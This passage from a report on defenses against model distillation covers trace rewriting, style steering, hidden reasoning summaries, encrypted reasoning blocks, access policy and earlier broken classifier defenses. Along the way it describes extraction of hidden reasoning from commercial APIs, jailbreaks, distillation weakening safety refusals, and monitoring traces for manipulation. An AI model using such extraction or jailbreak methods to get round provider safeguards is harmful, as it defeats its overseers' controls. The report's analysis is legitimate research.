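A provider can also let the teacher finish and then have another model rewrite the reasoning. Ma and colleagues searched automatically for the best rewriting instruction. They had a language model propose instructions, trained proxy students on text rewritten under each one, and used the students' scores to guide the next round of proposals. Students trained on text rewritten under the best instruction scored below 20 percent on both GSM8K and MATH, up to 61 percent lower than students trained on the original traces. That instruction did better than several methods that used gradients to choose replacement tokens.

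The teacher's measured accuracy also rose, by about 3 percent on GSM8K and 22 percent on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected its mistakes. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, while the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion and was far stronger. A leading provider is unlikely to see the same gain, because it has no stronger model to correct its own, and a weaker one might introduce errors. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, so a distiller in this experiment would have done better to ignore the teacher and train on the rewriting model's outputs.

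*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* describes a gentler method, which removes the model's self-talk and puts each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that supports it. Ma and colleagues consider this method better at preserving meaning but say it has a limited effect on student models.

Several 2026 methods edit the trace more selectively. *Protecting the Trace* alters the sentences that matter most to the reasoning, without needing a proxy student. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) complicates the presentation of the reasoning after the teacher has produced its answer, to shift the student's learning away from the core steps. Neither method interferes with how the teacher reaches its answer. But the sentences that matter most to a student are probably also the ones a customer needs to follow or check the solution, so a response may be less useful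 even if its final answer is correct.

### Changing the style for suspected distillers

Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose altering only the responses sent to accounts that a separate detector has flagged. They argue that refusals and bans alert a distiller, who can then open new accounts. A distiller who keeps receiving plausible answers continues to pay for them and may discover the problem only after training a student model.

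Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defense draws on a finding by Lippmann and Yang (2025) that distilled models gain much of their reasoning ability by copying the teacher's style. If so, training on responses written in a bad style should produce a weaker student. To induce such a style, they had the teacher answer 200 problems plainly and then in the chosen style. They averaged the teacher's internal activations over each set of responses and subtracted the plain average from the styled one to get a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the teacher writes pushes its response toward the style.

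Besides the digressions on unrelated topics described earlier, the system uses three other styles. In one, the teacher reaches a wrong number, retracts it and starts again. Another uses dense technical jargon, and the last imitates informal notes. The system picks a style at random for each request so that a distiller can't defeat it by filtering out just one pattern.

With Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, as the teacher, the mixture lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 9 to 11 percent in three passive students and by 6 to 7 percent in the strongest, Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by about 6 to 12 percent. Digressions alone lowered one student's GSM8K accuracy by up to 32 percent, although the teacher was more accurate in this style than in any other. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions.

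These are modest losses for a distiller, and a capable model can undo much of the damage by rewriting the responses in plain language. The defense also has to alter most of the distiller's data to work. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay altered half of the training responses or fewer, students did about as well as those trained on unaltered text, and the harm became pronounced only when three-quarters were altered. A distiller that sent half of its queries from accounts the provider hadn't flagged would lose very little.

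### The cost to honest customers

Customers may get slower responses and stranger text as well as lower accuracy. Antidistillation sampling runs the proxy twice for each token. With a 3-billion-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, this adds roughly 86 percent to the computation, assuming computation is proportional to the number of parameters. The same proxy would add a much smaller percentage to a very large commercial model.

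Ngo and Chattopadhyay compared three defenses on the Gemma teacher. They timed 20 GSM8K problems and separately counted faulty responses.

| | No defense | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Style steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 20 problems | 200 s | 719 s | 1,107 s | 236 s |
| Average length in tokens | 247 | 512 | 1,465 | 314 |
| Responses with repetition loops | not given | 10.40% | 4.46% | 0.50% |
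| Responses with no final answer | not given | 19.48% | 4.91% | 1.03% |

DOGe generated each token as fast as the undefended teacher, but its responses were almost six times as long. Customers who pay by the token would pay more and wait longer. Ngo and Chattopadhyay were comparing competing methods with their own, on a teacher the competing methods weren't designed for, so those methods might perform better with more careful tuning.

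Other researchers report similar problems with the text itself. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher using antidistillation sampling sometimes switched languages partway through answering an English question. *Answer-then-Edit* describes irregular tokens, incoherent structure and grammatical errors. Both papers propose newer methods meant to avoid these faults.

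In one of Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests, the DOGe defense made text much less useful to a reader but left it good training material, the opposite of the intended effect. They raised DOGe's strength to just below the point where the teacher's output collapsed. The later part of each response degenerated badly, but a student trained on these responses still reached 91 percent on GSM8K because the opening part remained intact.

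### Use in commercial products

There is little public evidence that providers alter the wording of their models' answers in these ways. Kolter said in 2025 that antidistillation sampling was "not a practical approach yet". In September 2026 the American agencies advised altering responses to suspected distillers, but their advice doesn't show that any company has adopted a particular method.

The clearest sign of a related defense in a commercial product comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Source code that leaked in 2026 contained false tool definitions. A tool definition describes a function that a model may call, such as one that searches files, and lists the inputs the function takes. A student model trained on records full of invented tools could learn to call functions that don't exist.

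Decoy tool definitions differ from the methods above because they are part of the model's input, whereas antidistillation sampling changes its output. In principle, a provider could use decoys without making its explanations harder to read. They would be most relevant to a distiller copying how an agent uses tools, and would do little to protect a worked solution to a math problem. Nobody can tell from the leaked code how much the false definitions harmed any student model.

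## The view that answers can be sold while the reasoning is withheld

A provider can also withhold part of the text instead of changing its wording. Most customers pay for the answer rather than the reasoning trace. Someone who asks how far Jack drives in nine years wants the total and perhaps the two multiplications behind it, but has little use for the approaches the model tried and dropped. A student model can learn a lot from those dropped approaches. Supporters of withholding therefore think a provider can remove most of a response's training value and still give customers what they want.

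A distiller can repair altered text by deleting a digression or rewording a strange sentence, but it can't repair a trace it never received. The strongest evidence for this view is the experiment by Jiang described earlier, in which a student's mathematics score fell from 67.8 to 31.4 percent. That result probably overstates the protection a commercial provider gets, because Jiang cut the whole worked solution and left only the bare result, while commercial answers often include an explanation that a student can train on. Cutting the solution also lowered the teacher's own score from 78.4 to 12.6 percent. Commercial models still reason in full before they answer, so hiding the trace doesn't make them less accurate.

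### From o1 to summaries

The practice dates from September 2024, when OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. The company explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that users would see a model-written summary instead of the raw trace. It listed user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model's reasoning as factors in the decision. It didn't mention distillation by name, although "competitive advantage" presumably covers it.

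OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. It was partly making up for them by teaching the model to include in its answer any useful ideas from the trace. This helps customers, but it also puts those ideas into text that a distiller can collect.

Other companies showed more at first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide from Amazon Web Services. Google had removed Gemini's raw reasoning from its API, the interface that developers' programs use, but still displayed it in AI Studio, a website where developers try out models.

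Both companies switched to summaries in May 2025. Google announced its change in an unhappy user's forum thread titled *Massive Regression*. Anthropic made the change with Claude 4 and said it wanted to preserve visibility for users while "better securing our models", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025).

Anthropic initially withheld very little of Claude 4's reasoning. A smaller model condensed long traces, but Anthropic said this was necessary only about 5 percent of the time, because most traces were short enough to display in full. A distiller could still collect most traces, but not the full text of the longest ones, which presumably came from the hardest problems.

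### What customers see in late 2026

None of the three companies now shows raw traces to ordinary customers. The table below draws on OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown by default | Answer only | Answer only, on recent models | Answer only |
| Shown on request | Summary; some models may require the customer to verify its organization | Summary, written by a different model | Summary |
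| Encrypted copy of the reasoning | When OpenAI does not store the conversation | With every block of reasoning | With every block of reasoning |
| Reasoning tokens the customer pays for | All | All | All |

Anthropic also tries to stop customers from getting the trace through prompts. Several of its recent models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction".

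A summary can still give away the whole method. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary lists every division in the Euclidean algorithm:

$$1071 = 2 \times 462 + 147$$
$$462 = 3 \times 147 + 21$$
$$147 = 7 \times 21 + 0$$

The last divisor, 21, is the result, and the visible answer then explains the same algorithm. Hiding the raw trace protects almost nothing here, because a customer needs the same three lines to understand the method that a student would learn from. Hiding it should protect more on long problems, where the trace contains failed attempts and checks that the summary and answer leave out.

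### Why the customer's software stores an encrypted trace

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the customer's software usually sends the whole conversation again each time. If the trace is missing from that conversation, the model has to continue without the reasoning behind its earlier steps.

OpenAI and Google offer to store conversations on their own servers, which solves the problem. For customers who don't want a provider to keep their data, the provider encrypts the trace and returns it. The customer's software saves the encrypted trace and sends it back with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model.

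Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* gives an example in which a user asks a model to check flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, to book a taxi for two hours before departure:

1. The model works out what to do and asks the customer's software to look up the flight. Google sends this request along with an encrypted block.
2. The software finds that the flight is delayed until noon. It returns this result together with the block.
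3. The model picks up its earlier reasoning and asks the software to book a taxi for 10 a.m. Google sends a second block with this request.

Google Cloud compares the block to a "save state", a saved position in a video game. With Gemini 3 models, the API returns an error if the software leaves out a required block.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes two other functions of these blocks. Encryption helps keep competitors from harvesting the reasoning for distillation. Each block also carries an authentication tag, a short code that depends on its contents. If a customer alters the reasoning to steer the model, the tag no longer matches and the provider can reject the block. Panfilov and colleagues still recovered hidden reasoning from all three companies' models.

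Blocks from the newest models work only under certain conditions. OpenAI discards a block if the customer switches to a less capable model, a different model family or another organization, and describes this as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Starting with GPT-6.2, it also discards a block if someone has edited the earlier part of the conversation. Blocks from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. These rules inconvenience some honest customers. For instance, a developer who moves a half-finished task to a cheaper model may lose the first model's reasoning.

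Encryption can't hide what a model does with its tools. In the taxi example, the customer's software carries out the flight lookup and the booking, so Google has to send both requests in readable form. A distiller can train a student on this sequence of actions without seeing the reasons for them. According to Libon and colleagues, the leaked source code of Claude Code contained a feature with a similar limit. It summarizes what the model writes between tool calls but leaves the calls visible.

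### Reasons unrelated to distillation

OpenAI's fullest argument for hiding o1's reasoning was about safety monitoring. If a trace is readable and accurately reflects the model's reasoning, the company can check it for signs that the model is, for example, trying to manipulate the user. The model has to write freely for this to work, because training it to keep its trace polite and within company policy might teach it to leave out what a monitor needs to see. But without that training, the trace may contain material that OpenAI doesn't want to show users. Hiding the trace lets the company skip the training without showing users that material.

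Privacy and misuse are further reasons to withhold the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found personal information and passwords in hidden traces. They also found cases in which a model wrote hazardous information in its reasoning, then refused the dangerous request in its answer.

When Anthropic omits the reasoning summary, the answer also starts to appear slightly sooner, because the server doesn't have to send the reasoning text first. Libon and colleagues say that providers use summaries both to reduce delays and to limit extraction.

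Providers might therefore hide traces even if this did nothing to stop distillation, so it is only weak evidence of an effective defense that all three companies hide traces.

### What customers and outside researchers lose

Developers complained most about debugging. When a model gives a wrong answer, the trace can show whether it misread the instructions, made a false assumption or miscalculated. One developer quoted in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* said it was impossible to diagnose problems accurately without the raw reasoning.

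In the *Massive Regression* thread, Google conceded that the summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug prompts and check Gemini's assumptions, and promised to work on better ones. A Google representative added that raw reasoning might eventually become "a critical requirement of all AI systems", because models were doing more of their work, including tool use, inside the trace.

Summaries are also less reliable than the record they replace. In 2026, three OpenAI models returned empty summaries to developers who chose the "concise" setting, as a forum moderator confirmed in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. The cause was apparently a fault. Some customers don't realize they are reading a summary. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the developer McCanna describes opening saved session logs to read the model's reasoning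 and finding only a 600-character encrypted signature.

Customers also pay for text they can't read. In a sample response from Google, a logic puzzle about three people's houses uses 297 reasoning tokens and 171 answer tokens. The hidden part therefore makes up

$$\frac{297}{297 + 171} \approx 63\%$$

of the output that the customer pays for. Harder problems can take far more. OpenAI says its models may use tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and it advises new developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. If a developer sets the limit too low, the model can use up the allowance before it writes any of the answer, and the customer pays for a response with nothing in it.

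This billing annoyed some developers from the start. The software developer Willison called it frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, and repeated the complaint about Claude 4 in *Updated Anthropic model comparison table*. Providers can reply that the hidden work improves the answer, and that they report how many tokens it took. But a customer who sees only the count can't judge whether the model used those tokens well.

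When a company withholds a model's reasoning, outside researchers lose a way to check what the model is doing. OpenAI's argument for monitoring applies to anyone who studies a model, but only the company can read the raw reasoning. A researcher who suspects that a model considered misleading a user has to rely on its answer and a summary. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, which may omit the sentence the researcher needs to see.

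Providers could give full traces to selected people under contract. In 2025, Anthropic invited customers who needed raw reasoning to contact its sales team, and McCanna reports that access now requires an enterprise agreement. This arrangement keeps traces from anonymous distillers while giving some developers and auditors access. However, the company decides who may inspect its models, which is a serious weakness if the purpose is independent scrutiny.

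More detailed summaries would help everyone, including distillers. Withholding reasoning therefore involves the same trade-off between utility and leakage as altering the text, except that the provider makes it by choosing how much detail to put in the summary.

### Developers who publish full traces

Developers who release a model's weights can't hide its reasoning, because anyone who runs the model can read every token it writes. OpenAI hides the reasoning of its paid models, but its downloadable gpt-oss models give developers full access to their reasoning, as a user confirmed in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. Hiding the reasoning of gpt-oss would make little sense, since a rival that wants its abilities can copy the model.

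Visible reasoning can also attract customers. VentureBeat described it as a key advantage that Gemini 2.5 Pro had over OpenAI's o1 and o3 before Google removed the feature. A company that hides its reasoning gives that advantage to competitors that show theirs.

Reasoning traces from open models also limit what a closed provider can protect by withholding its own. A distiller that can't get the best commercial model's reasoning can still train its student on traces from gpt-oss or another open model. It then misses only what the commercial model's traces would have added, which may be a lot if that model is far ahead on the task and very little if an open model solves the same problems about as well.

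## The view that access should be guarded and ordinary distillation left alone

Some critics think providers are misdirecting their effort when they alter text or hide reasoning to make a model's outputs worse training material. One group holds that a provider can't protect text after releasing it, and should instead control who receives it and pursue people who misuse it. Others, including developers of open models, hold that training on another model's outputs is normal and mostly beneficial. They object only to the fraud that some distillers commit to get those outputs.

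The two positions are compatible, and both favor shutting down fake accounts, but they differ over honest customers. Suppose a graduate student buys 10,000 answers under her own name and trains a small model on them. Someone who wants to guard access may want the provider to notice her and check what she is building, while a defender of ordinary distillation sees nothing to guard against.

### Protection around the text

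A provider that guards access can send every customer the same unaltered answers. It checks who is opening an account, watches for signs of harvesting, enforces its terms, and tests rivals' finished models for evidence of copying. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts the signs of harvesting into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who holds the account, where the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time.

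Some support for this approach comes from people who study output-level defenses. Jiang tested several and concluded that they were generally insufficient to prevent distillation. Libon and colleagues warn that an oversold defense could do more harm than none, because policymakers and lawyers might rely on it and neglect stronger measures. Even *Answer-then-Edit*, which proposes editing traces, suggests that preventing distillation may have to become a matter of access control and monitoring. Its method could be combined with identity checks, so that authorized customers get the original traces and everyone else gets the edited ones.

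*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), which proposes a way to identify distilled copies after they are made, adds the commercial argument that developers might be more willing to keep releasing strong models and selling access to them if they could reliably detect distillation.

Guarding access subjects honest customers to more checks and surveillance. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, warned that many ways of restricting distillers would probably also flag legitimate customers. Privacy promises also limit monitoring. According to CNAS, Amazon's cloud service guarantees that it won't share customers' prompts or outputs with the companies whose models it hosts, so Anthropic may see little of what a customer does with Claude there.

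Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that identity checks can defeat China's gray market in American AI. Intermediaries forge identity documents and, if that fails, recruit people in low-income countries to complete the checks in person. Their customers include professors, programmers and hobbyists. Some intermediaries also sell logs of these customers' requests and responses to companies that build models. These sales are a serious difficulty for the whole approach, because the logs contain ordinary requests from people who weren't harvesting anything.

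### Lambert's defense of a standard technique

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models at the Allen Institute for AI, calls distillation an industry standard in his Interconnects commentary. He cites the institute's own Olmo models, which learned from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's recent Nemotron models, which learned in large part from Chinese ones. He also cites Elon Musk, who eventually answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI. Lambert adds that providers have mostly not enforced their terms against distillation.

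Lambert also points out that it is hard to tell which models are distilled. A developer might use a commercial model to create training examples for a small program that converts PDF files to plain text. The developer then uses the program to convert many documents and trains a new language model on the results. The commercial model contributed to the new one, but only through a tool for reading files. Anyone writing a rule against "distilled models" would have to decide whether it covers the new model.

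Lambert calls "distillation attack" a "horrible term" because he fears it will make people associate an ordinary research method with crime. The Chinese laboratories accused of such attacks trained on outputs, but they also disguised their identities or tried to extract reasoning that the provider had withheld. Lambert would call that conduct jailbreaking or abuse. In a companion post, Interconnects suggests that "synthetic data" better describes most distillation today.

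Lambert cares about the choice of words because lawmakers may write rules to match them. Chinese companies would probably ignore a broad rule, while Western academics and small companies would have to obey it or accept the legal risk. The rule would also hurt them if it made it risky to use Chinese open models, which many of them build on. Lambert estimates that replacements would take more than six months to develop and gain users, and that many researchers would have moved to closed platforms or other subjects by then.

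So far this is a prediction. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the US government had not put the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. CNAS, which favors sanctions, wants them narrow enough to spare legitimate research. But the worry is reasonable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which also supports sanctions, acknowledges that they could raise hard questions for American firms whose products use Chinese open models.

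Lambert doesn't defend the campaigns, and wants American companies to be able to sell access without losing their intellectual property. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, takes a similar position. Xu says Anthropic has the right to turn away customers, just as a restaurant does, but expects a complete cutoff to be only a temporary setback for the Chinese laboratories that distill. These laboratories distill because they lack good data, which Xu thinks a Chinese data industry could supply.

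### Sokhansanj's case against owning outputs

Sokhansanj objects to the word "theft" much as Lambert objects to "attack". A distiller receives text that the company chose to return, rather than breaking into the company's systems and downloading the model. Toner makes the related point that a thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its capabilities at once, whereas a distiller gets material for one part of a longer training process.

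Sokhansanj therefore wants policymakers to decide what they are trying to prevent. If foreign rivals are gaining access under false names, the government can help companies identify fraudulent accounts and let them share what they know. If policymakers fear that dangerous capabilities will spread, the government should first find out how much distillation contributes to that.

In Sokhansanj's view, neither concern justifies giving companies a property right in their models' outputs. Such a right would let them control how other people use text that their employees did not write. AI companies have themselves learned from published research, open-source software and their users' data. Sokhansanj argues that letting them stop others from learning from their models would further concentrate capability and economic power.

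Toner treats distillation as one kind of misuse among several. The monitoring that finds distillers can also find people planning scams or cyberattacks, so Toner concludes that money spent on it does more good than money spent on measures aimed only at distillation. A campaign against distillation alone could even be harmful if it took staff away from looking for cyberattacks.

### When distillation becomes a security matter

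The companies and agencies on the other side object to the scale and purpose of particular campaigns, not to distillation itself. Anthropic describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the NSA, CISA and FBI also call it legitimate. CNAS's definition of "adversarial distillation" requires both unauthorized access and a model that serves a foreign adversary or a company under that adversary's jurisdiction.

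They argue first that distillation weakens US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which are meant to slow Chinese AI development. A laboratory that trains on Claude's answers benefits from the American chips Anthropic used to generate them, and can save its own chips for other purposes. The resulting model may also end up in military or surveillance systems. CNAS cites a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, which has worked with a company on a system that uses DeepSeek's technology. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that copying could weaken the incentive to invest in leading models.

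The Chinese cases involve both unauthorized access and a foreign beneficiary. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory can hardly get it there without deception or a middleman. The disagreement would matter more if a Chinese company openly bought the same text from a provider that allowed it. The security argument would apply just as strongly, because the gain in capability would be the same, but Lambert and Sokhansanj would have no fraud to object to.

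The strength of the security argument depends on how much distillation improves Chinese models. The army example shows that China's military uses Chinese models, but not that those models would have been much worse without outputs from American models. Just Security concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

### Whether copied models lack safeguards

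Anthropic also says that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", such as training to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, went further in an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International. He wrote that the campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

Distillation can remove safeguards unintentionally. Developers teach a model to refuse partly by showing it examples of refusals. A distiller who collects answers to mathematics and programming problems gets few refusals for the student to imitate. Training on those answers can also weaken refusals that the student had already learned. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this in several model families after distillation on harmless tasks.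 *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports a similar breakdown in a student that learned only from a teacher's harmless answers.

A trainer who cares about safety may be able to limit the damage. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to use distillation to make students harder to jailbreak, that is, to trick into answering forbidden requests. The students became easier to jailbreak instead. Cleaning the training data reduced this effect and, for two models, reversed it, although the students' reasoning still got worse. Most of the students had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

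Government tests of released models give mixed support to Anthropic's claim. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. The American agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. In British and American tests reported by NIST, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But the agencies also accuse Z.AI of distillation, and NIST (2026) found its GLM-5.2 model potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models.

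These tests can't show that distillation caused the weaknesses, because a developer that never distilled anything might also neglect safeguards. Isolating the cause would require training the same model with and without the teacher's outputs. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a student can acquire a teacher's abilities without its refusals, and that whoever trains the student decides whether to add them. Even if the developer of an open model adds safeguards, users who run the model themselves can get around them, as NIST notes. The added danger from such a model then comes mainly from the capabilities it gained through distillation.

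### The charge of inconsistency

Many people found these complaints hard to accept from companies that had trained their models on other people's work. In January 2025, Vincent asked how AI companies could claim a right to train on anything they could get while denying competitors the right to train on model outputs. Vincent compared a company trying to enforce its terms to a lone driver in the carpool lane making a citizen's arrest of another lone driver.

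Sherman (2025), in *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee*, made the same charge against OpenAI, citing allegations that it had used copyrighted books and transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. A year later, Newsday reported, OpenAI told lawmakers that China was "appropriating and repackaging American innovation". Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's accusations alongside the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Willems (2025), in *The Fair Use Paradox*, put the charge in legal terms, arguing that the more persuasively AI companies defend training on others' text as fair use, which needs no permission under US copyright law, the weaker their position against distillers becomes.

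The best reply distinguishes training on a text from how someone obtained it. The first US federal rulings on training with copyrighted books made a similar distinction. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) explains that both courts held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but they differed over pirated copies. A company can consistently accept that anyone may train on lawfully obtained text while objecting to the use of forged credentials to gain access.

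A company that relies on this reply gives up its moral complaint against a customer who pays honestly and then trains a rival model, even though providers' terms also forbid this. The reply is also awkward for a company that obtained some of its own training data improperly. But a company's past conduct doesn't affect whether a copied model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and Sherman agrees that theft of American companies' intellectual property is a real problem. The inconsistency therefore weakens the companies' claim to own what their models write much more than the security argument.

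### What the four views disagree about

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much secrecy a company deserves. Much of it turns on seven questions that evidence can help answer:

1. Did earlier defenses that altered a model's outputs survive once attackers studied them? If most of them failed quickly, a new one needs stronger evidence.
2. Does altered text still make poor training material when the distiller cleans it, selects from it or trains further? People who favor altering text need it to.
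3. Can a distiller reconstruct the hidden reasoning, or manage without it? If so, withholding it protects much less than the difference between training on traces and training on answers suggests.
4. How much does a distiller gain, and how long would a defense delay it? The security argument needs the gain to be large, which Sokhansanj considers unproven.
5. Can a provider tell a distiller from an honest customer? Guarding access depends on this, and so does any plan to alter only suspects' responses.
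6. Do terms of service and existing laws stop anyone from training on outputs, especially in another country?
7. Can a provider prove from a finished model that its developer copied? Without such proof, a provider that misses the harvesting has little chance of enforcing its terms later.

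## What the record of earlier broken defenses shows

Most earlier defenses that altered a model's outputs failed once researchers designed attacks against them. The best-documented cases involve image classifiers, which return a probability for each possible label instead of text. From 2019 onward, several teams altered those probabilities to spoil the training of student models, but other teams found ways to train students on the altered probabilities anyway.

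### Poisoned probabilities

The 2016 extraction attacks still worked when a service returned only its most probable label. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) found much the same for larger image classifiers. Student models trained on that label alone lost 0.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at most 23.4 percent on a harder set of bird photographs.

Their own defense changes the probabilities so that training on them moves the student's weights in a different direction. Suppose *y* is the original list of probabilities and *ỹ* is the altered one. A training step on *y* moves the weights in the direction *G*ᵀ*y*, where each row of *G* is the gradient of one label's log-probability. The provider looks for the altered list whose direction differs most from the original:

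$$\max_{\tilde y} \left\| \frac{G^\top \tilde y}{\|G^\top \tilde y\|} - \frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|} \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde y - y\|_1 \le \varepsilon$$

The budget *ε* limits the total change in the probabilities. If the original probabilities are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, changing them to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 makes a total change of 0.4. The largest possible total is 2. The provider computes *G* on a proxy student, as in antidistillation sampling.

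The defense did well against a passive student. After 50,000 queries, the student recognized 69.8 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 99.1 percent without the defense, while the teacher lost less than one point of accuracy. On the bird photographs, the student fell from 65.1 to 41.9 percent and the teacher lost about 2 points. Orekondy and colleagues estimated that the defense made each query 10 to 100 times less useful to a distiller.

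They then tried to defeat the defense themselves. Their best method was to discard the probabilities and train the student on the top label. One version of the defense never changed the top label, so customers lost no accuracy. The method restored the student's original performance against that version. When the defense could change the top label, the student still lost 9 points. That loss came entirely from wrong labels, since the student saw nothing else.

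A later attack, D-DAE, tries to recover the original probabilities. The distiller runs the defense on its own small models to get pairs of original and altered probabilities, then trains a network to reverse the alteration. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested D-DAE on Caltech256, a set of photographs of 256 kinds of object, with a defense budget of 1 and the teacher's top label unchanged. A passive student reached 66.2 percent accuracy, a student trained with D-DAE reached 80.2 percent, and a student facing no defense reached 83.0 percent.

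Tang and colleagues also built their own attack, which runs the defense on many possible lists and stores the results in a table. Given an altered list, the attack averages the originals whose stored results are very close to it. This brought the student to 82.8 percent, so the defense had almost no effect. However, they kept the table manageable by sampling near the true probabilities, which a real distiller wouldn't know. A distiller with far more computing power might therefore reach 82.8 percent, but D-DAE's 80.2 percent is more realistic.

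### The teacher that was supposed to be undistillable

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021) made the bolder claim in *Undistillable* that no student could learn from their "nasty teacher". To make this teacher, they retrained a classifier to keep labeling pictures correctly while moving its probabilities as far as possible from those of a normal copy. The retrained classifier gives high probabilities to a few unrelated labels as well as the right one, so a picture of a dog may also score highly as a bird. DOGe, the language-model defense described earlier, has a training objective of almost the same form.

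On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the retraining lowered the teacher's accuracy from 77.44 to 77.42 percent. A student using MobileNetV2, a small design, scored 73.11 percent after learning from the normal teacher and 3.45 percent after the nasty one. Other students lost much less accuracy. ShuffleNetV2, another small design, fell from 74.24 to 64.49 percent.

Kundu, Sun and colleagues refuted the claim within the year in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation* (2021). They attached a second output partway through the student's network, then used the teacher's probabilities to train only the layers up to that point and the correct labels to train the whole network. In their tests, an ordinary MobileNetV2 student scored 7.13 percent and the modified one scored 66.62 percent.

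In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) repaired the teacher's outputs without changing the student's design. One of their methods divides the teacher's raw scores by a large number, which flattens the false peaks, and then mixes the result with the correct label. The other trains a short series of models, each made to disagree with the one before it, and averages their outputs. Averaging weakens the false peaks because they differ from model to model. Each method raised a MobileNetV2 student's accuracy from 3.15 to about 71 percent.

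This was less of a defeat than it looks. The students in these tests had the correct labels as well as the teacher's probabilities, and MobileNetV2 could reach 68.90 percent from the labels alone. Learning from a normal teacher raised that to 72.75 percent, so distillation was worth 3.85 points. The better of the two methods reached 71.06 percent, and the share of the gain it recovered was

$$\frac{71.06 - 68.90}{72.75 - 68.90} = \frac{2.16}{3.85} \approx 56\%$$

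The nasty teacher still removed 44 percent of the benefit of distillation. Kundu and colleagues' result is even weaker, because their MobileNetV2 scored 69.24 percent without any teacher, so a distiller in that position would have done better to ignore the teacher's probabilities.

Other pairings went better for the distiller. One of Jandial and colleagues' ShuffleNetV2 students scored 75.23 percent, slightly more than the 74.43 percent it reached with a normal teacher. They also ran a smaller test without correct labels, which is closer to the situation of someone copying a commercial model. In that test, flattening the scores raised ShuffleNetV2 from 64.41 to 74.17 percent.

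Jandial and colleagues then used one of the models from their own attack as a stronger nasty teacher. This teacher was up to 2 points less accurate and lowered some students' scores by almost 10 points more than the original had, but they report its scores only for students trained in the ordinary way. The label "undistillable" has also stayed in use after the first version of the claim failed. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) applies it to specially adjusted language models.

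### The defenses that held

Tang and colleagues compared seven defenses on Caltech256. Under the strongest attack on each, five let the student come within about 2 points of the 83.0 percent accuracy it reached without a defense. One of the five alters its answers only when a picture looks unlike those the classifier was trained for. Such defenses assume that a distiller's queries look unusual, an assumption *MISLEADER* (2025) describes as increasingly unreliable.

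The table gives the student's accuracy, in percent, under four of the seven. ModelGuard-W and ModelGuard-S are Tang and colleagues' own proposals.

| Defense | Passive student | Student using D-DAE | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction poisoning, top label unchanged | 66.2 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0 | 51.0 | 80.8 |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Top label only | 72.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |

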